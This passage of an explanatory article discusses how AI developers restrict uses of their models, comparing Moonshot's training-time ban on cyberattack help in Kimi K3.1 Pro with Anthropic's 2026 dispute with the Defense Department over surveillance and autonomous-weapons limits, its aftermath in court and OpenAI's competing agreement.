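The removal doubled the share of the test that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. A likely reason is that breaking into software uses the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot could hardly remove those from a model it wanted programmers to use.

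A ban built into the training needs no applications, collects no personal data, and applies even to people who would never have asked for permission. But the hospital testers get the same weaker model as the criminals, and Moonshot can't exempt the testers by changing a setting, as Anthropic can. The ban also may not last, because other developers can train a published model further. Moonshot would learn little about whether the ban had prevented any attacks, since it sees only the use that passes through its own service.

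### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

The background to Anthropic's caution about military customers is a dispute with the largest potential one, the Department of Defense. The department gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military came to use Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The department then pressed Anthropic to drop both limits.

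The department said that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, and that the law and its own policies already governed both. In its view, a supplier should not be able to decide which military operations were acceptable. A senior official complained to reporters that the limits had large grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block one. The department was arguing for blanket permission, limited only by the law.

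Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on February 26. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the department on improving them. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent. He said that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not held back the military's adoption of its models.

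Fixed limits should spare the supplier and the customer from discussing each use, but only where the wording is clear. Limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons clearly do not cover a program that summarises maintenance manuals. It is harder to say how many people's records make surveillance "mass", or whether a drone is fully autonomous if an officer approves an area but not each target. Somebody has to answer such questions, and if the supplier has a say, the unclear cases are subject to case-by-case permission despite the fixed limit.

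Urgency makes this worse. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Amodei about using Claude against a nuclear missile headed for the United States. By their account, he replied that they could call and work it out. Anthropic called this false and said it had agreed to allow missile defence. A contract could let the user act first in an emergency and explain within a day, as the EU does with face recognition. That would not have resolved the department's deeper objection to a private company judging the explanation.

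#### After the deadline

Anthropic let the department's February 27 deadline pass. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously used this kind of measure only for suppliers it feared a foreign adversary could exploit. The designation could do Anthropic much more harm than losing one contract, because it could stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

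OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause on weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Tying a limit to these rules avoids disputes over separate definitions, but it also lets the customer narrow the limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism.

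Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, made under a different law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but free to work for other agencies. Neither was a final judgment on whether the government had acted lawfully.

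The two sides kept working together elsewhere despite the quarrel. In June, Anthropic worked with the US government to launch the first access to Mythos 5. By November, the government was helping decide which organisations could use Claude to test power grids and the systems that move money between banks.
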